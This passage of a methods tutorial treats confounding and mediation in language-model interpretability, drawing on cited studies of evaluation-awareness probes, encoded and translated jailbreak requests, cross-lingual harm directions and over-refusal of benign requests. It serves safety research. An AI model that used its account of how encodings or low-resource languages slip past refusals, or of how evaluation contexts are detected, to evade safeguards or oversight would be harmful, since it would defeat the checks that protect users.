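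Sometimes no twin exists. *Can Mechanistic Interpretability Help Explain LLM Agent Failures?* (Aghzal, Geva and colleagues, 2026) studied a web agent, a program in which a language model navigates websites by clicking and typing. At each step, the model (Qwen2.5-7B-Instruct) had to choose from a list of possible actions. In 32.6% of 2,071 actions it hallucinated, meaning it produced an action that was not on the list.

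Aghzal and colleagues built pairs by taking steps where the model had chosen a valid action, deleting that action from the list, and running the model again. The deletion led to a hallucination in only 38% of cases. Keeping only those cases would select prompts by their outputs, which can create a spurious association. At the next step, the model chose the same action in both runs only 28% of the time, and the two runs were often on different pages. Patching between them would then transfer a different page and history along with any variable of interest.

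### Crossed designs

A crossed design deliberately varies the suspected confounder. For example, pairing each of two prompt formats with each of two values of X gives four groups of prompts, and format no longer predicts X.

*Is Evaluation Awareness Just Format Sensitivity?* (Devbunova, 2026) applies this design to probes for evaluation awareness. Researchers commonly train these probes to distinguish benchmark questions from chat messages. But benchmark questions follow rigid templates, such as multiple choice, so a probe can succeed by detecting the template. Devbunova therefore added two groups: chat messages that a language model had rewritten as benchmark questions, and opening lines from a conversational benchmark. She trained one probe on the original two groups and another on all four, using activations from Llama-3.1-8B-Instruct. The table shows the percentage of each group that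 each probe classified as evaluation.

| Probe's training data | Evaluation, benchmark format | Evaluation, casual format | Deployment, casual format | Deployment, benchmark format |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Usual contrast | 98.8% | 0.0% | 0.0% | 94.5% |
| All four groups | 98.5% | 100.0% | 0.0% | 7.2% |

The first probe was almost perfect on the kinds of prompt it had trained on and almost entirely wrong on the two new groups. Length did not explain this, because Devbunova had sampled the chat messages so that their length distribution matched that of the benchmark prompts. Before matching, the median was 113 characters for chat messages and 248 for benchmark prompts. Formality didn't explain it either, because the probe almost never classified chat messages as evaluation when they were rewritten in an academic tone without a template.

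Rewriting prompts can introduce new confounders. Some of Devbunova's rewrites contained answers that the rewriting model had filled in, which partly hid the effect of format. The first probe classified 55–70% of the multiple-choice rewrites as evaluation before she removed the answers, and 94–95% afterwards.

The second probe could also have succeeded by detecting traces of the prompts' sources. All its evaluation prompts came from four benchmarks, and all its deployment prompts came from one collection of chats, before or after rewriting. Crossing ruled out format as an explanation, but not source. Separating source from context would require evaluation and deployment prompts from new sources. Devbunova acknowledges that some of her groups are stand-ins, and she does not claim that models lack evaluation awareness.

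Nayan and colleagues later used the same four groups to test whether models themselves could identify the evaluation prompts. They measured this with AUROC, the probability that a model rates a random evaluation prompt above a random deployment prompt, where 0.5 is chance. Gemma 2 9B's AUROC fell from 0.676 on an earlier set of chat transcripts to 0.508 on the crossed set, and Llama 3.1 8B's fell from 0.644 to 0.491. The change of data may explain part of the drop. But on the crossed set, these models scored above 0.9 on evaluation prompts in benchmark format and near zero on deployment prompts in the same format, which suggests they were classifying prompts by format.

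In the same study, probes kept an AUROC above 0.98 under rewrites that pushed the models' own answers below chance. So a probe can still decode a distinction that the model's answers no longer reflect.

Crossing also helps with interventions. With all four groups, a team can patch M between prompts that differ in context but share a format, and then between prompts that differ in format but share a context. If only the second patch changes the behaviour, M carries the effect of format. The main drawback is that each additional two-valued feature doubles the number of groups, so crossing all five features in the first table with X would take 64 groups.

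### Held-out formats

A check that takes less work is to develop the result in one prompt format and test it in another. Aghzal and colleagues trained a probe to predict whether the web agent was about to hallucinate, then steered the model along the probe's direction, away from hallucination. The original prompts listed the available actions in JSON, and the test prompts gave the same 300 tasks with the actions in a numbered list. The table shows the percentage of hallucinated actions that steering corrected (the fix rate) and the percentage of valid actions that it turned into hallucinations (the break rate).

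| Steering strength | JSON: fix rate | JSON: break rate | Numbered list: fix rate | Numbered list: break rate |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 10 | 43.9% | 0.0% | 19.4% | 0.0% |
| 20 | 75.6% | 3.1% | 41.9% | 2.3% |
| 40 | 85.4% | 7.0% | 58.1% | 7.0% |

At every strength, the vector corrected far fewer hallucinations in the new format, though it broke about as many valid actions. Aghzal and colleagues conclude that the direction is entangled with the prompt's format. The percentages are consistent with samples of only 41 hallucinated actions in the first format and 31 in the second. If those are the sample sizes, the size of the 27-point gap at strength 40 is uncertain, with a rough 95% interval of 7 to 48 points. The new prompts also told the model to write its answer in the new format, so the experiment does not show whether the input or output format made the difference.

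Every prompt behind the vector used JSON, so format was constant and could not have confounded the original result. Format *modifies* the effect of the vector, meaning the effect differs in size between formats. The original result still holds for JSON prompts, but the team should name the format in its claim, because it would be too broad to claim that the direction controls hallucination in general.

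Testing on a held-out format can show that a result depends on format, but not why. The model might represent hallucination along a different direction when it reads numbered lists, or the original direction might mix hallucination with something specific to JSON. A test in one new format also gives little evidence about other formats.

### Adjusting by strata

Sometimes a team must work with the prompts it has. It can then sort them into groups (*strata*) by the suspected confounder C, compare runs only within each stratum, and average the results. The back-door adjustment formula expresses this:

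P(Y | do(M = m)) = Σ_c P(Y | m, c) P(c)

The left side is the distribution of Y if we *set* M to m in every run. On the right, P(Y | m, c) is the distribution of Y among runs in stratum c where M happened to equal m, and P(c) is that stratum's share of all runs. An unadjusted comparison would instead weight each stratum by its share of the runs where M equals m, which leaves the estimate confounded.

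Suppose a team has 1,000 prompts, half about politics and half about cooking, and that M has no effect on toxicity.

| Topic | Runs with M high | Toxic | Runs with M low | Toxic |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Politics | 400 | 80 (20%) | 100 | 20 (20%) |
| Cooking | 100 | 2 (2%) | 400 | 8 (2%) |
| All | 500 | 82 (16.4%) | 500 | 28 (5.6%) |

Without adjustment, high M seems to triple the rate of toxic output. With adjustment, the rate is 0.5 × 20% + 0.5 × 2% = 11% for both high and low M, so the apparent effect disappears.

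The formula is valid under four conditions:

- C blocks every *back-door path* from M to Y, which is a path that starts with an arrow into M. In particular, no common cause of M and Y may remain outside C.
- C contains nothing that M influences.
- Every value of M under comparison occurs in every stratum. This is *positivity*, or overlap.
- Setting M to m has the same effect on Y as M reaching m by itself.

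The first and third conditions are hard to satisfy together in a neural network. M is a fixed function of the prompt, and the prompt can also affect Y through many routes that avoid M. Blocking all of them requires very fine strata, but M varies less as the prompts in a stratum become more alike. In the extreme case, each stratum is a single prompt with a single value of M, so no comparison is possible within it. Coarse strata such as "politics" avoid this problem but leave other common causes unblocked.

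Researchers who adjust for text in other fields face similar difficulties. The assumptions in *Exploring Sparse Autoencoders in Text-Based Causal Confounding Adjustment* (2026) include overlap and a text representation that captures the confounders. But a rich representation can also capture the treatment itself. *The Confounder Trap* (2026) considers topic models in which some topics do this. If X is harmfulness and one stratum is "violent crime", adjusting for topic removes much of the variation in X that the team wanted to study. The proposed remedy is to delete the words that signal the treatment before computing topics. This works more easily for models that only count words than for language models, where word order and context can also carry the confounding.

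Even when all four conditions hold, the formula gives only the effect of M on Y, which is one step short of mediation.

A team that can set M directly doesn't need the formula to estimate this effect, because it can carry out do(M = m). Zhu, Zeng and colleagues (2026) make this argument in *CRAFT* for medical models that read both images and text. Because features such as lexical overlap could influence both an attention head and the answer, they take a prompt with misleading text and replace its activations with those from a twin that has the same image and question but no conflict. This cuts the back-door paths into M, but the twins may still differ in length or vocabulary as well as in conflict. Strata remain useful here, because a team can restrict patching to pairs of prompts on the same topic and report the indirect effect for each topic.

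### Topic and the search for toxic neurons

*Removing Spurious Correlation from Neural Network Interpretations* (Fotouhi, Bahadori and colleagues, 2024) is the main attempt to adjust for topic inside a language model. Earlier researchers had looked for a small set of neurons responsible for toxic text, hoping to switch them off. Fotouhi and colleagues point out that toxic language is more common in some topics, such as politics, so a search for toxic neurons may find neurons that are active in all political text, toxic or not.

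Two small models, Bloomz 1B7 and Phi-3-mini, completed prompts from the RealToxicityPrompts data set. GPT-4 labelled 7.5% of Bloomz's responses and 5.2% of Phi-3-mini's as toxic. A clustering algorithm then sorted the prompts into three topics. The toxicity rates by topic were 8.7%, 6.6% and 7.5% for Bloomz, and 5.9%, 4.8% and 5.0% for Phi-3-mini.

Fotouhi and colleagues then estimated the indirect effect of the prompt through each feedforward network, without overwriting any activations. Instead, they reweighted ordinary runs. Let q be the prompt of a run, q′ another prompt, n the activation and x the topic. After some rearrangement by Bayes' rule, the weight on the run's toxicity label is:

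[f(n | q′, x) / f(n | q, x)] × [f(q) / f(q | x)]

Here f is a probability density. The first ratio is large when the activation is more typical of q′ than of q among prompts on that topic. The second ratio evens out the topics. The weighted average estimates how toxic the output would be if the prompt were q but the component behaved as it does for q′. Because these densities are hard to estimate and can produce extreme weights, the study uses *entropy balancing*, which seeks the most nearly equal weights that remove the correlation between prompts and topics.

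Fotouhi and colleagues plotted the indirect effects of Bloomz's 25 feedforward networks and Phi-3-mini's 33, with and without the adjustment for topic. The adjusted curves were flatter, especially for Bloomz. They conclude that more of the networks contribute to toxicity, so it is less localized than it first appears, but they don't quantify how much less.

There are several reasons to treat this conclusion as tentative:

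- The analysis covers whole feedforward networks, each with thousands of neurons, so it doesn't show whether a few neurons within one of them matter most.
- Its baseline is the same weighting method without topic. It does not show that adjusting for topic would change the results of patching.
- The three clusters differ little in toxicity, by about two percentage points in Bloomz and one in Phi-3-mini. Topic measured this coarsely could create only a modest spurious association.
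- Positivity is doubtful, because each prompt produces its own activations and another prompt will almost never produce the same ones. Fotouhi and colleagues acknowledge this. They compress both prompts and activations to 25 dimensions to increase the overlap, which may discard information that matters.

Their causal graph has an arrow from topic to toxicity that bypasses the prompt, but a language model receives only the prompt. Topic can therefore affect the response only as a feature of the prompt, though it might also affect GPT-4's label directly. Adjusting for topic is easier to interpret as narrowing X to the differences among prompts on the same topic.

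Fotouhi and colleagues did not test whether switching off the components they identified reduces toxicity, leaving that to future work. No later study appears to have tested their finding directly. *CausalDetox* (2026) also allows for hidden confounders when it selects attention heads, but it selects them to reduce toxicity, not to measure how localized toxicity is. A direct test would patch each component between toxic and non-toxic cases, once with pairs on the same topic and once with pairs on different topics, and compare how many components are needed to reproduce the effect. Fotouhi and colleagues' study gives a good reason to match prompts by topic, but weak evidence about how toxicity is distributed.

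### Adding the mediator to a regression

Another common shortcut is to intervene on the model, measure a supposed mediator afterwards, and add that measurement to a regression. If the coefficient on the intervention shrinks, the amount of shrinkage doesn't necessarily equal the share of the effect that passes through the mediator.

Shihab, Akhter and colleagues (2026) report such a shrinkage in *Spectral Tail Interventions in Decoder-Only Language Models* but decline to interpret it this way. They edited the weights that determine which earlier tokens an attention head attends to, deleting the 1% of directions along which those weights act most strongly. In Llama-3.1-8B, the average score on five reasoning benchmarks fell from 57.9 to 35.1. Random edits of matched size lowered it only to 54.8. The edit's size alone therefore does not explain its large total effect.

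Shihab and colleagues proposed that the edit works by disrupting attention. They ran 400 examples with and without the edit. With the edit, attention in selected heads became more spread out, and the share of attention on relevant tokens fell by 18 percentage points. Errors in which the model assigned a value to the wrong person or quantity rose by 21 points. When they added these two attention measures to a regression, the coefficient on the edit shrank by 46%. They call this a descriptive decomposition and don't assign a causal percentage to either measure, because they did not randomize the measures and other factors might influence both attention and errors.

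A small example shows how misleading the shrinkage can be. Let T be 1 if the experimenter edits the model and 0 otherwise, assigned at random. Let U be the difficulty of the problem, which the experimenter does not measure. Suppose harder problems both spread attention and cause errors, so that:

M = T + U and Y = 2T + U

M has no influence on Y. A regression of Y on T alone correctly gives a coefficient of 2. When we add M to the regression, the coefficient on T falls by half, to 1, because substituting U = M − T into Y = 2T + U gives Y = T + M. This happens even though none of T's effect passes through M.

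This happens because the second regression compares edited and unedited runs with the same M. If M is 1 in both, the edited run had a problem of difficulty 0 and the unedited run had one of difficulty 1. Randomizing the edit gave the two groups equally difficult problems on average, but holding M fixed makes the difficulties unequal again.

The regression can also hide real mediation. Suppose M = T + U as before, but Y = M − U. All of the edit's effect passes through M, yet Y always equals T. The regression leaves the coefficient on T at 1 and gives M a coefficient of 0, so M appears not to mediate the effect.

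To interpret the shrinkage causally, a team would need the same no-confounding assumptions as analysts of human data, and a regression with the right form, including any interaction between T and M. With a language model, the team can instead set M directly. It could run the edited model on a problem using the attention pattern from the unedited model's run on the same problem, and measure how much the errors fall.

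## When the model cannot read its input

A model may be unable to read some prompts even when they are matched on topic, length and format. If a request is in an unusual encoding, or in a language that makes up little of the training data, the layers after the first few may hold almost no usable information about its content. This is easy to miss because the model produces an answer either way.

When a model cannot decode its input, internal variables that depend on the prompt's content weaken. The behaviour also changes, as the model guesses, refuses, repeats the text or answers a different question. Readability is then a confounder because it affects both the variables and the behaviour, and a variable can seem to control the behaviour even when it does not.

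Suppose a team asks a model 200 questions in several encodings, and the model can read only 100 of them. M is the activation along a direction, and it tends to be high when the model recognises the subject of a question. M has no influence on success. The model succeeds on 80% of readable questions and 20% of unreadable ones, whatever the value of M.

| Questions | M high | Correct | M low | Correct |
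|---|---|---|---|---|
| Readable | 90 | 72 (80%) | 10 | 8 (80%) |
| Unreadable | 10 | 2 (20%) | 90 | 18 (20%) |
| All | 100 | 74 (74%) | 100 | 26 (26%) |

Across all the questions, success is 74% when M is high and 26% when M is low. This 48-percentage-point difference comes entirely from readability, which raises M and success by separate routes. Adjusting for readability with the back-door formula gives a success rate of 0.5 × 80% + 0.5 × 20% = 50% whether M is high or low.

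Overwriting M would change nothing here, so a narrow intervention would reveal the mistake, but a broad one might not. Copying the entire residual stream from a run on the plain version of a question would raise success towards 80%. A team that called the copied vectors the model's representation of the subject would then be attributing the effect of everything the model read to a single concept.

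The same problem affects research on reasoning. *Your Reasoning Benchmark May Not Test Reasoning* (2025) sorts models' errors on visual puzzles into perception errors and reasoning errors. In one comparison, perception errors made up 68.8% of all errors when LLaVA-1.5 handled perception and 0% when GPT-4o did. A researcher who looked inside the LLaVA-1.5 system for the cause of its bad reasoning would mostly have been studying cases where it misread the picture.

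### Refusing everything

Safety testers often encode harmful requests, put them in a template that announces the encoding, and count how many the model refuses. They usually treat a high count as a sign of safety. *Refusing Everything Looks Safe* (Zhang, Xu and colleagues, 2026) points out that a model that refused everything in that format would score just as well.

Zhang and colleagues tested four open models of 7 to 8 billion parameters on JailbreakBench, a public set of 100 harmful requests, each with a benign counterpart on the same theme. Each model received both kinds in plain text, in the template without encoding, and in the template with encoding. They call the refusal rate on harmful requests minus the rate on benign ones the *harm gap*. It is large when refusal depends on the request's content.

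In the main comparison, Llama-3.1-8B refused 92% of harmful and 10% of benign requests in plain text, a gap of 82 points. With the encoding, it refused 99% of both, so the gap fell to 0. A separate run added the template-only condition. The table gives the percentages of harmful and benign requests each model refused in that run, with the gap in brackets.

| Model | Plain text | Template only | Template and encoding |
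|---|---|---|---|
| Llama-3.1-8B | 93 / 10 (83) | 99 / 83 (16) | 98 / 99 (−1) |
| Qwen2.5-7B | 93 / 11 (82) | 92 / 12 (80) | 88 / 33 (55) |
| Tülu 3 8B | 96 / 16 (80) | 98 / 46 (52) | 93 / 50 (43) |
| Mistral-7B | 37 / 1 (36) | 60 / 12 (48) | 91 / 64 (27) |

With the encoding, all four models refused between 88% and 98% of harmful requests, but their refusal rates on benign requests ranged from 33% to 99%. Testing only harmful requests would be misleading because the models would look almost equally safe.

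Most of Llama's result comes from the template rather than from a failure to decode the input. Llama already refused 83% of the benign requests in the template-only condition, where the text was readable. Its gap shrank by 84 points, and the template accounts for 67 of them (95% interval 56 to 78). For Qwen, the template reduced the gap by about 2 points and the encoding by about 25. When Zhang and colleagues asked the four models to decode and restate requests in this encoding, each succeeded on 88–98% of them.

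Mistral did fail to decode its input in another encoding. It refused every request, harmful or benign, and could not restate any of them. Zhang and colleagues class this result as a decode failure and do not assign it a harm gap. The other three models could restate all the requests in this encoding, and their harm gaps were 18 points (Llama), 77 (Qwen) and 38 (Tülu). Readability therefore depends on both the model and the prompt, so a team has to test it again for every model it studies.

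Llama refused 99% of both harmful and benign requests in one encoding, and Mistral refused 100% of both in another. The benign refusals show that refusal had stopped depending on harm in both cases, but only the restatement test shows that the causes differ. If a researcher found no internal harm signal in either model, the result would add little for Mistral, since any signal that depends on the content should be weak when the model can't recover the content. The same result would be interesting for Llama, because it could recover the content.

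In the template-only condition, the template still refers to an encoding that isn't there, so some refusals may be responses to the mismatch. With the encoding, the models refuse close to 100% of harmful requests, so Zhang and colleagues can't tell from the harm gaps whether the encoding makes the models treat harmful and harmless requests alike or merely pushes both refusal rates towards a ceiling. They also chose their thresholds on the same 200 requests for which they report the gaps.

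Scoring can also hide a decoding failure. A model that can't read a request often just repeats it, and the language model that judged refusals was instructed to count this as a refusal. When Zhang and colleagues gave the judge 1,500 responses that consisted only of encoded text, it labeled every one a refusal. They therefore recomputed each harm gap without these repetitions and discarded the conditions where the gap changed too much. The encoding in the table passed this test for all four models.

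Tülu's developers released checkpoints from three successive stages of training, so Zhang and colleagues could track how the harm gap changed. From the first stage to the last, it rose from 55 to 80 points in plain text and from 20 to 46 with the encoding. Refusal of encoded harmful requests fell from 99% to 94%, a change of five requests that could be chance, so a tester who sent only harmful requests would have seen no improvement. Testing only encoded requests can also mislead. In an earlier version of their analysis, Zhang and colleagues saw refusal of encoded benign requests fall and concluded that training was repairing the effect of the encoding, but refusal of plain benign requests had fallen as well.

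### The probe that Zhang and colleagues withdrew

If refusal no longer depends on harm, the model may have lost the information that a request is harmful, or it may still have that information but not use it. To find out which, Zhang and colleagues trained a linear probe to separate harmful from benign requests using the models' activations on plain text, then applied it without retraining to activations on the encoded versions. The probe separated harmful from benign encoded requests almost perfectly in all four models. This seemed to show that the models still represented harm but had stopped acting on it.

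Zhang and colleagues later withdrew the result because they had trained the probe on plain-text versions of the same 200 requests they used to test it. When a model can decode a request, its activations on the encoded and plain versions are similar, so the probe could succeed by recognising individual requests. When they excluded some requests from training and tested the probe on their encoded versions, the AUROC fell to between 0.62 and 0.81. In each model, this was lower than a probe's AUROC on new plain-text requests.

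One of the two safeguards that failed to catch the error was a test against shuffled labels, which can show that a score is unlikely to be due to chance but cannot identify what produced it. Harmful requests averaged 86 characters and benign ones 74, and length alone separated them with an AUROC of 0.65. A longer request usually stays longer after encoding, so a probe can use length to beat chance even on text that the model cannot read.

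The other safeguard was a "decode-impossible floor", which Zhang and colleagues built for a probe of the requests' content. They ran the probe on encodings that the model demonstrably could not decode, so any apparent success had to come from something other than decoded content. They set the floor two standard deviations above the probe's mean score on these encodings. Of 15 encodings, 14 passed the shuffled-label test, but only two scored above the floor.

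The floor, measured on encodings the model can't decode at all, is a good control for length and other superficial features, but it can't reveal whether a probe is recognising individual requests. Recognition works best when the encoded activations resemble the plain ones, which happens when the model decodes well, so it adds little to the floor. A team that trains a probe in one condition and tests it in another therefore needs both a floor and a split by underlying request, so that no request in the test set appears in training in any form.

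Zhang and colleagues leave the original question open. The lower scores on new requests suggest that the representation of harm is degraded, but they rest on only 100 requests of each kind, and no intervention tested whether the model used what remained. The remedy is more or better training data if the representation is degraded, or a repair to whatever should read it if it is intact.

### Checking what the model can read

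A team that uses unusual inputs can protect itself with five checks.

| Check | What the team does | What it establishes |
|---|---|---|
| Comprehension of each item | Asks the model, in a separate run, to restate each prompt in plain language | Which prompts the model can read |
| Benign arm | Sends harmless requests on the same themes in the same encoding | Whether refusal still depends on harm |
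| Template-only arm | Puts plain text inside the encoding template | How much of the change the template causes |
| Unreadable condition | Repeats the analysis in an encoding that the model cannot restate | What refusal rate or probe score arises without any decoded content |
| Readable items alone | Repeats the analysis on prompts that the model can restate | Whether the result survives without decoding failures |

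Testing whether the model can read each item lets researchers compare readable and unreadable prompts within the same condition. Nawal, Baser and Gurusamy (2026), in *Disentangling Language Effects on Tool Admission and Post-Retrieval Safety*, did this with harmful requests in seven languages. Each model could fetch a web page that would help with the request, and they measured how often the model's answer was harmful after it fetched the page. Separately, they asked the model to summarise the request's goal in English. Four models of 3 to 14 billion parameters recovered the goal of 99.2% of English requests, but only 10.0–48.4% of those in Igbo, Swahili, Lao and Haitian Creole.

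In these four models, the share of harmful answers fell from an average of 64.3% in English to 52.7% in the four lower-resource languages. The share of refusals stayed near 25% while unusable answers rose from 8.2% to 22.0%, so the drop does not indicate greater caution. Nawal and colleagues then split the requests by the result of the comprehension test, leaving out requests to reproduce copyrighted text. Harmful answers rose from 67.9% in English to 71.0% in the other languages on requests the models understood, and fell from 63.8% to 53.7% on requests they did not understand. Most of the apparent gain in safety therefore came from requests the models had misread.

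The comprehension test and the answers came from separate runs, so Nawal and colleagues treat the link as observational. More than half of the answers to misunderstood requests were still harmful. This may be because the web page stayed in English, so a model that could not summarise the request could still have copied from the page.

The test has errors in both directions. A strict scorer marks good restatements as failures. Zhang and colleagues first required an exact match or a contained string, and correcting this changed 328 results from failure to success across two models. A model might also refuse to restate a harmful request that it had read correctly, in which case it should restate a larger share of benign requests than of harmful ones. Zhang and colleagues found the two rates within 2 points of each other in 15 of 16 combinations of model and encoding. The exception was Tülu,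 which restated 88% of harmful requests and 78% of benign ones, the opposite of what refusal would produce. An untested item should count as missing, because recording it as a failure makes the model look less able to read than it is.

Survey researchers have a similar problem with questions that check whether respondents are paying attention. Nakamura and Imai (2026), in *A General Statistical Framework for Attention and Manipulation Checks*, re-examined an experiment with three comprehension questions. About 82% of the treated respondents passed each one, but only 66% passed all three, so the choice of passing rule changes who counts as having understood. They show that three imperfect checks are enough to estimate how many respondents truly understood, provided that the errors on the checks are independent given true understanding and background characteristics. A team could likewise ask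 a model to restate a prompt, answer a factual question about it and pick its paraphrase from a list. The errors probably would not be independent, though, if one lenient judge scored all three.

When it is impractical to test comprehension item by item, a model's responses to benign requests give indirect evidence of it. *SpeechJBB* (2026) tested audio models on spoken requests in one language and in a mix of two. When the languages were mixed, compliance with benign requests fell from 70.9% to 55.7%, and off-topic or uncomprehending answers rose from 4.6% to 16.7%, so the models clearly understood less. But harmful answers to harmful requests rose from 16.4% to 20.9%. A model that misses the point of a request can't give an on-topic harmful answer, so *SpeechJBB* concludes that misunderstanding does not explain the rise. This is evidence against complete misunderstanding, but a model might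 understand enough of a request to answer it and still miss the words that mark it as harmful.

### When comprehension is a step on the causal path

Whether a team should adjust for comprehension depends on its question. In the example with 200 questions, the team wanted the effect of M on success, and it had to adjust for readability because readability was a common cause of both. If X is the encoding itself, comprehension is a step on the path from X to Y, because an encoding makes some text unreadable and unreadable text lowers success.

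Suppose the model can read every question in plain text but only 40% of them when they are encoded, and success is again 80% on readable questions and 20% on unreadable ones. The encoding lowers success from 80% to 0.4 × 80% + 0.6 × 20% = 44%, a total effect of 36 points. Among readable questions, success is 80% in both conditions, so adjusting for readability removes a real effect. The adjusted comparison tests only whether the encoding affects success in some way other than by making text unreadable.

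An encoding can also prevent a refusal through M. If a model refuses only when its harm signal M is high, an encoding that hides the content will keep M low, and the model will not refuse. M then mediates part of the encoding's effect, even though the original cause is a decoding failure. Looking only at readable prompts would miss this. The team can test for it by running an unreadable prompt with M set to its value on the plain version and checking whether the refusal returns. Even if it does, that would not show that the model has a particular weakness in recognising harm, since the encoding will have hidden the rest of the content too.

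Selecting readable items can even create an apparent effect where there is none. *Effects conditional on post-treatment events generated by independent mechanisms* (2026) describes how this *collider bias* arises when the treatment affects the variable used for selection and that variable shares causes with the outcome. Suppose half of a team's harmful requests are simple and half are complicated. The model refuses 90% of the simple ones and 50% of the complicated ones, and encoding the requests changes none of these refusals. The model therefore refuses 70% of requests in both conditions, and the true effect is zero. But the model can read every request in plain text and only the simple ones when encoded. If the team keeps only the requests the model could read in each condition, it will compare 70% in plain text with 90% in the encoding and report a rise of 20 percentage points.

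*Post-treatment problems* (2025) splits such a comparison into the effect among units that would pass the check under treatment and the difference in *untreated* outcomes between those units and the units that pass without treatment. In the example, the effect is 0 and the difference is 90 − 70 = 20 points. *A First Course in Causal Inference* (2023) notes that comparing groups at the same value of a variable measured after treatment generally has no causal interpretation unless the treatment leaves that variable unchanged.

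In a survey, each respondent usually sees only one condition, so nobody knows whether the same person would have passed the check in the other. With a language model, the team can run every prompt in both conditions and keep only those that pass in both. In the example, only the simple requests remain. The model refuses 90% of them in both conditions, so the false effect disappears, but the result then applies only to simple requests.

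Zhou, Yao and colleagues (2026) selected prompts in this way in *Component Translation and Judge-Labelled Refusal*. They split each harmful request into the instruction (such as "write a script") and the harmful content, then translated one part into Spanish or Chinese and left the other in English. In both languages, Gemini 2.5 Flash refused about 5.3 percentage points more often when the instruction was the translated part, but neither difference was statistically significant after their planned correction for multiple tests. In a separate run, Gemini correctly recovered both parts of 70.4% of the prompts.

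When Zhou and colleagues kept only requests that Gemini could recover in both versions, the difference became 4.6 points for Spanish and 6.0 for Chinese. Failure to read the prompts therefore does not seem to explain the difference. They call this a sensitivity analysis and keep the unrestricted estimate as their main result, because translation itself affects comprehension and the restriction changes which requests the result describes. Reporting both estimates this way is a sensible default when a treatment can make text harder to read.

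### When the model recognises harm but does not refuse

Models often refuse a harmful request in English but comply with its translation. One possible explanation is that the model cannot read the translation. In *Decided Upstream, Written Late*, however, Kompella and Mahajan (2026) describe a model that appears to fail at a later stage. They studied Sarvam-30B, a model for English and the major Indian languages, with 100 pairs of harmful and benign requests in English, Hindi, Bengali, Punjabi, Tamil and Malayalam.

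For each language, they computed a harm direction by subtracting the average activation on benign requests from the average on harmful ones. In the middle layers these directions were nearly the same across languages. Their cosine similarity, which is 1 for identical directions and 0 for perpendicular ones, was about 0.90 between English and the Indian languages and 0.95 among the Indian languages.

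High cosine similarity does not rule out a decoding failure. If the model could read only 60% of the Hindi requests, and the unreadable ones contributed no difference between harmful and benign, the Hindi direction would point the same way but be only 60% as long. The directions for Indian languages were shorter, at 22 to 25 against 37.4 for English. Kompella and Mahajan interpret this as a stronger encoding of harm in English, but they report no item-by-item comprehension test that would rule out a decoding failure.

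Their steering experiment is better evidence that the model read its input. They took requests in Indian languages that the model had complied with and, at every generation step, added a harm-direction vector about 27% as long as the residual stream. The model then refused 65% of the harmful requests (95% interval 50% to 78%) but only 4% of the benign ones. Because the vector was the same for both, the difference must come from something the model had taken from the requests. A random vector of the same length produced refusals in about 13% of the harmful cases.

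Kompella and Mahajan place the fault between recognising harm and producing a refusal. The change in activations that accompanies a refusal was nearly perpendicular to the harm direction in every layer, and largest in the last layers. Sarvam-30B is a *mixture-of-experts* model, in which each layer sends a token through a few of many small networks. The experts most associated with harm overlapped considerably between English and the Indian languages in a middle layer, but no more than chance by the last layer. When Kompella and Mahajan halved the contribution of the last layer's attention, which had been working against refusal, the model refused 54% of the harmful requests it had previously answered.

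The detailed account covers one model, which writes out its reasoning before it answers. A language model labelled its refusals. A second model, Qwen3-30B-A3B, had a similar arrangement of late components that promote and oppose refusal. But it does not write out its reasoning, so the claims about how a refusal builds up during generation could not be tested on it.

Aziz, Hanif and Koto (2026), in *Low-Resource Safety Failures Are Action Failures, Not Representation Failures*, reached a similar conclusion from three other models and 23 languages. Average refusal of harmful requests fell from 87.9% in languages with plenty of text on the web to 43.9% in those with little. A harm direction derived from the well-resourced languages still separated harmful from harmless requests in the others, mostly with an AUROC above 0.85. They trained and tested on different requests, so this result avoids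 the error that invalidated Zhang and colleagues' probe. The harm scores were lower in the poorly resourced languages, and adding more of the direction restored many refusals.

One of their results shows why a benign arm matters here too. Among the six languages with the least text, Qwen2.5-7B refused harmful requests most often in Yoruba, at 43.5%. But it also refused 39.8% of harmless requests in Yoruba, so its refusals hardly depended on whether a request was harmful. In Swahili it refused 22.9% of harmful requests and 9.0% of harmless ones. Ranking the languages by refusals of harmful requests alone would put Yoruba above Swahili, even though the model distinguished harmful from harmless requests better in Swahili.

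Aziz and colleagues could decode harmfulness from the activations, while the small models in Nawal and colleagues' study usually failed to recover the goal of a request in the lower-resource languages. These findings can both be true, even though both studies covered Swahili and included Llama-3.1-8B. A model that recognises the word for "bomb" in a sentence it otherwise can't follow has enough information for a probe to classify the request as harmful, but not enough to say what the request asks for. Decoding harmfulness therefore doesn't show that the model understood the request. To tell whether a failure to refuse began with reading, with recognising harm or with acting on it, a team needs to run both a harm probe and a comprehension test on the same requests.

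## Measuring how much of an effect passes through a component

Once a team knows that the model can read the prompts, the team can start to intervene. Teams usually measure mediation by patching, which they can do in two directions. The two directions can give very different results for the same component.

### Patching step by step

Wang, Variengien and colleagues (2022), in *Interpretability in the Wild*, studied how GPT-2 small finishes a prompt like "When Mary and John went to the store, John gave a drink to". The right answer is "Mary", the indirect object. Following the procedure that Heimersheim and Nanda (2024) set out in *How to use and interpret activation patching*, a team would test one component of the model like this:

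1. Choose two prompts. The *clean* prompt produces the behaviour. The *corrupted* prompt changes whatever the team wants to trace and keeps the rest the same. Wang and colleagues kept the sentence but put in three unrelated names, so that no name repeats and the sentence has no single right answer.
2. Run the model on one prompt and store its activations.
3. Run the model on the other prompt, but overwrite the component's activation with the stored one. All later layers compute as usual from the altered value.
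4. Compare the output with that of the same run without the patch.

The last step requires a number for the output, and Wang and colleagues used the *logit difference*. A logit is the raw score the model gives a possible next token before converting scores to probabilities. Here, the logit difference is the logit of "Mary" minus that of "John". Over 100,000 clean sentences, the difference averaged 3.56, and the right name had the higher logit 99.3% of the time.

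Heimersheim and Nanda also favour the logit difference. Each component adds its output to the residual stream, and these additions translate roughly into additions to the logit difference. Changes in probability are harder to interpret, since a component that adds 2 to a logit can raise a probability by 1 percentage point or by 40, depending on the starting probability. Accuracy is even less suitable for exploratory work, because it misses any contribution too small to change the model's top answer. However, the logit difference also rises when a patch only lowers the wrong answer's logit, so Heimersheim and Nanda recommend checking the two logits separately.

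### Noising and denoising

*Noising* corrupts one component in a clean run, and *denoising* restores one component in a corrupted run. Let a be the clean prompt, a′ the corrupted prompt, and Y(a, M(a′)) the output when the prompt is a but component M has its value from a′. Noising gives Y(a, M(a′)), denoising gives Y(a′, M(a)), and the two unpatched runs give Y(a, M(a)) and Y(a′, M(a′)). The table gives invented values for these four outputs.

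| Run | Notation | Output |
|---|---|---|
| Clean | Y(a) | 4.0 |
| Clean, with M corrupted (noising) | Y(a, M(a′)) | 3.5 |
| Corrupted, with M restored (denoising) | Y(a′, M(a)) | 2.0 |
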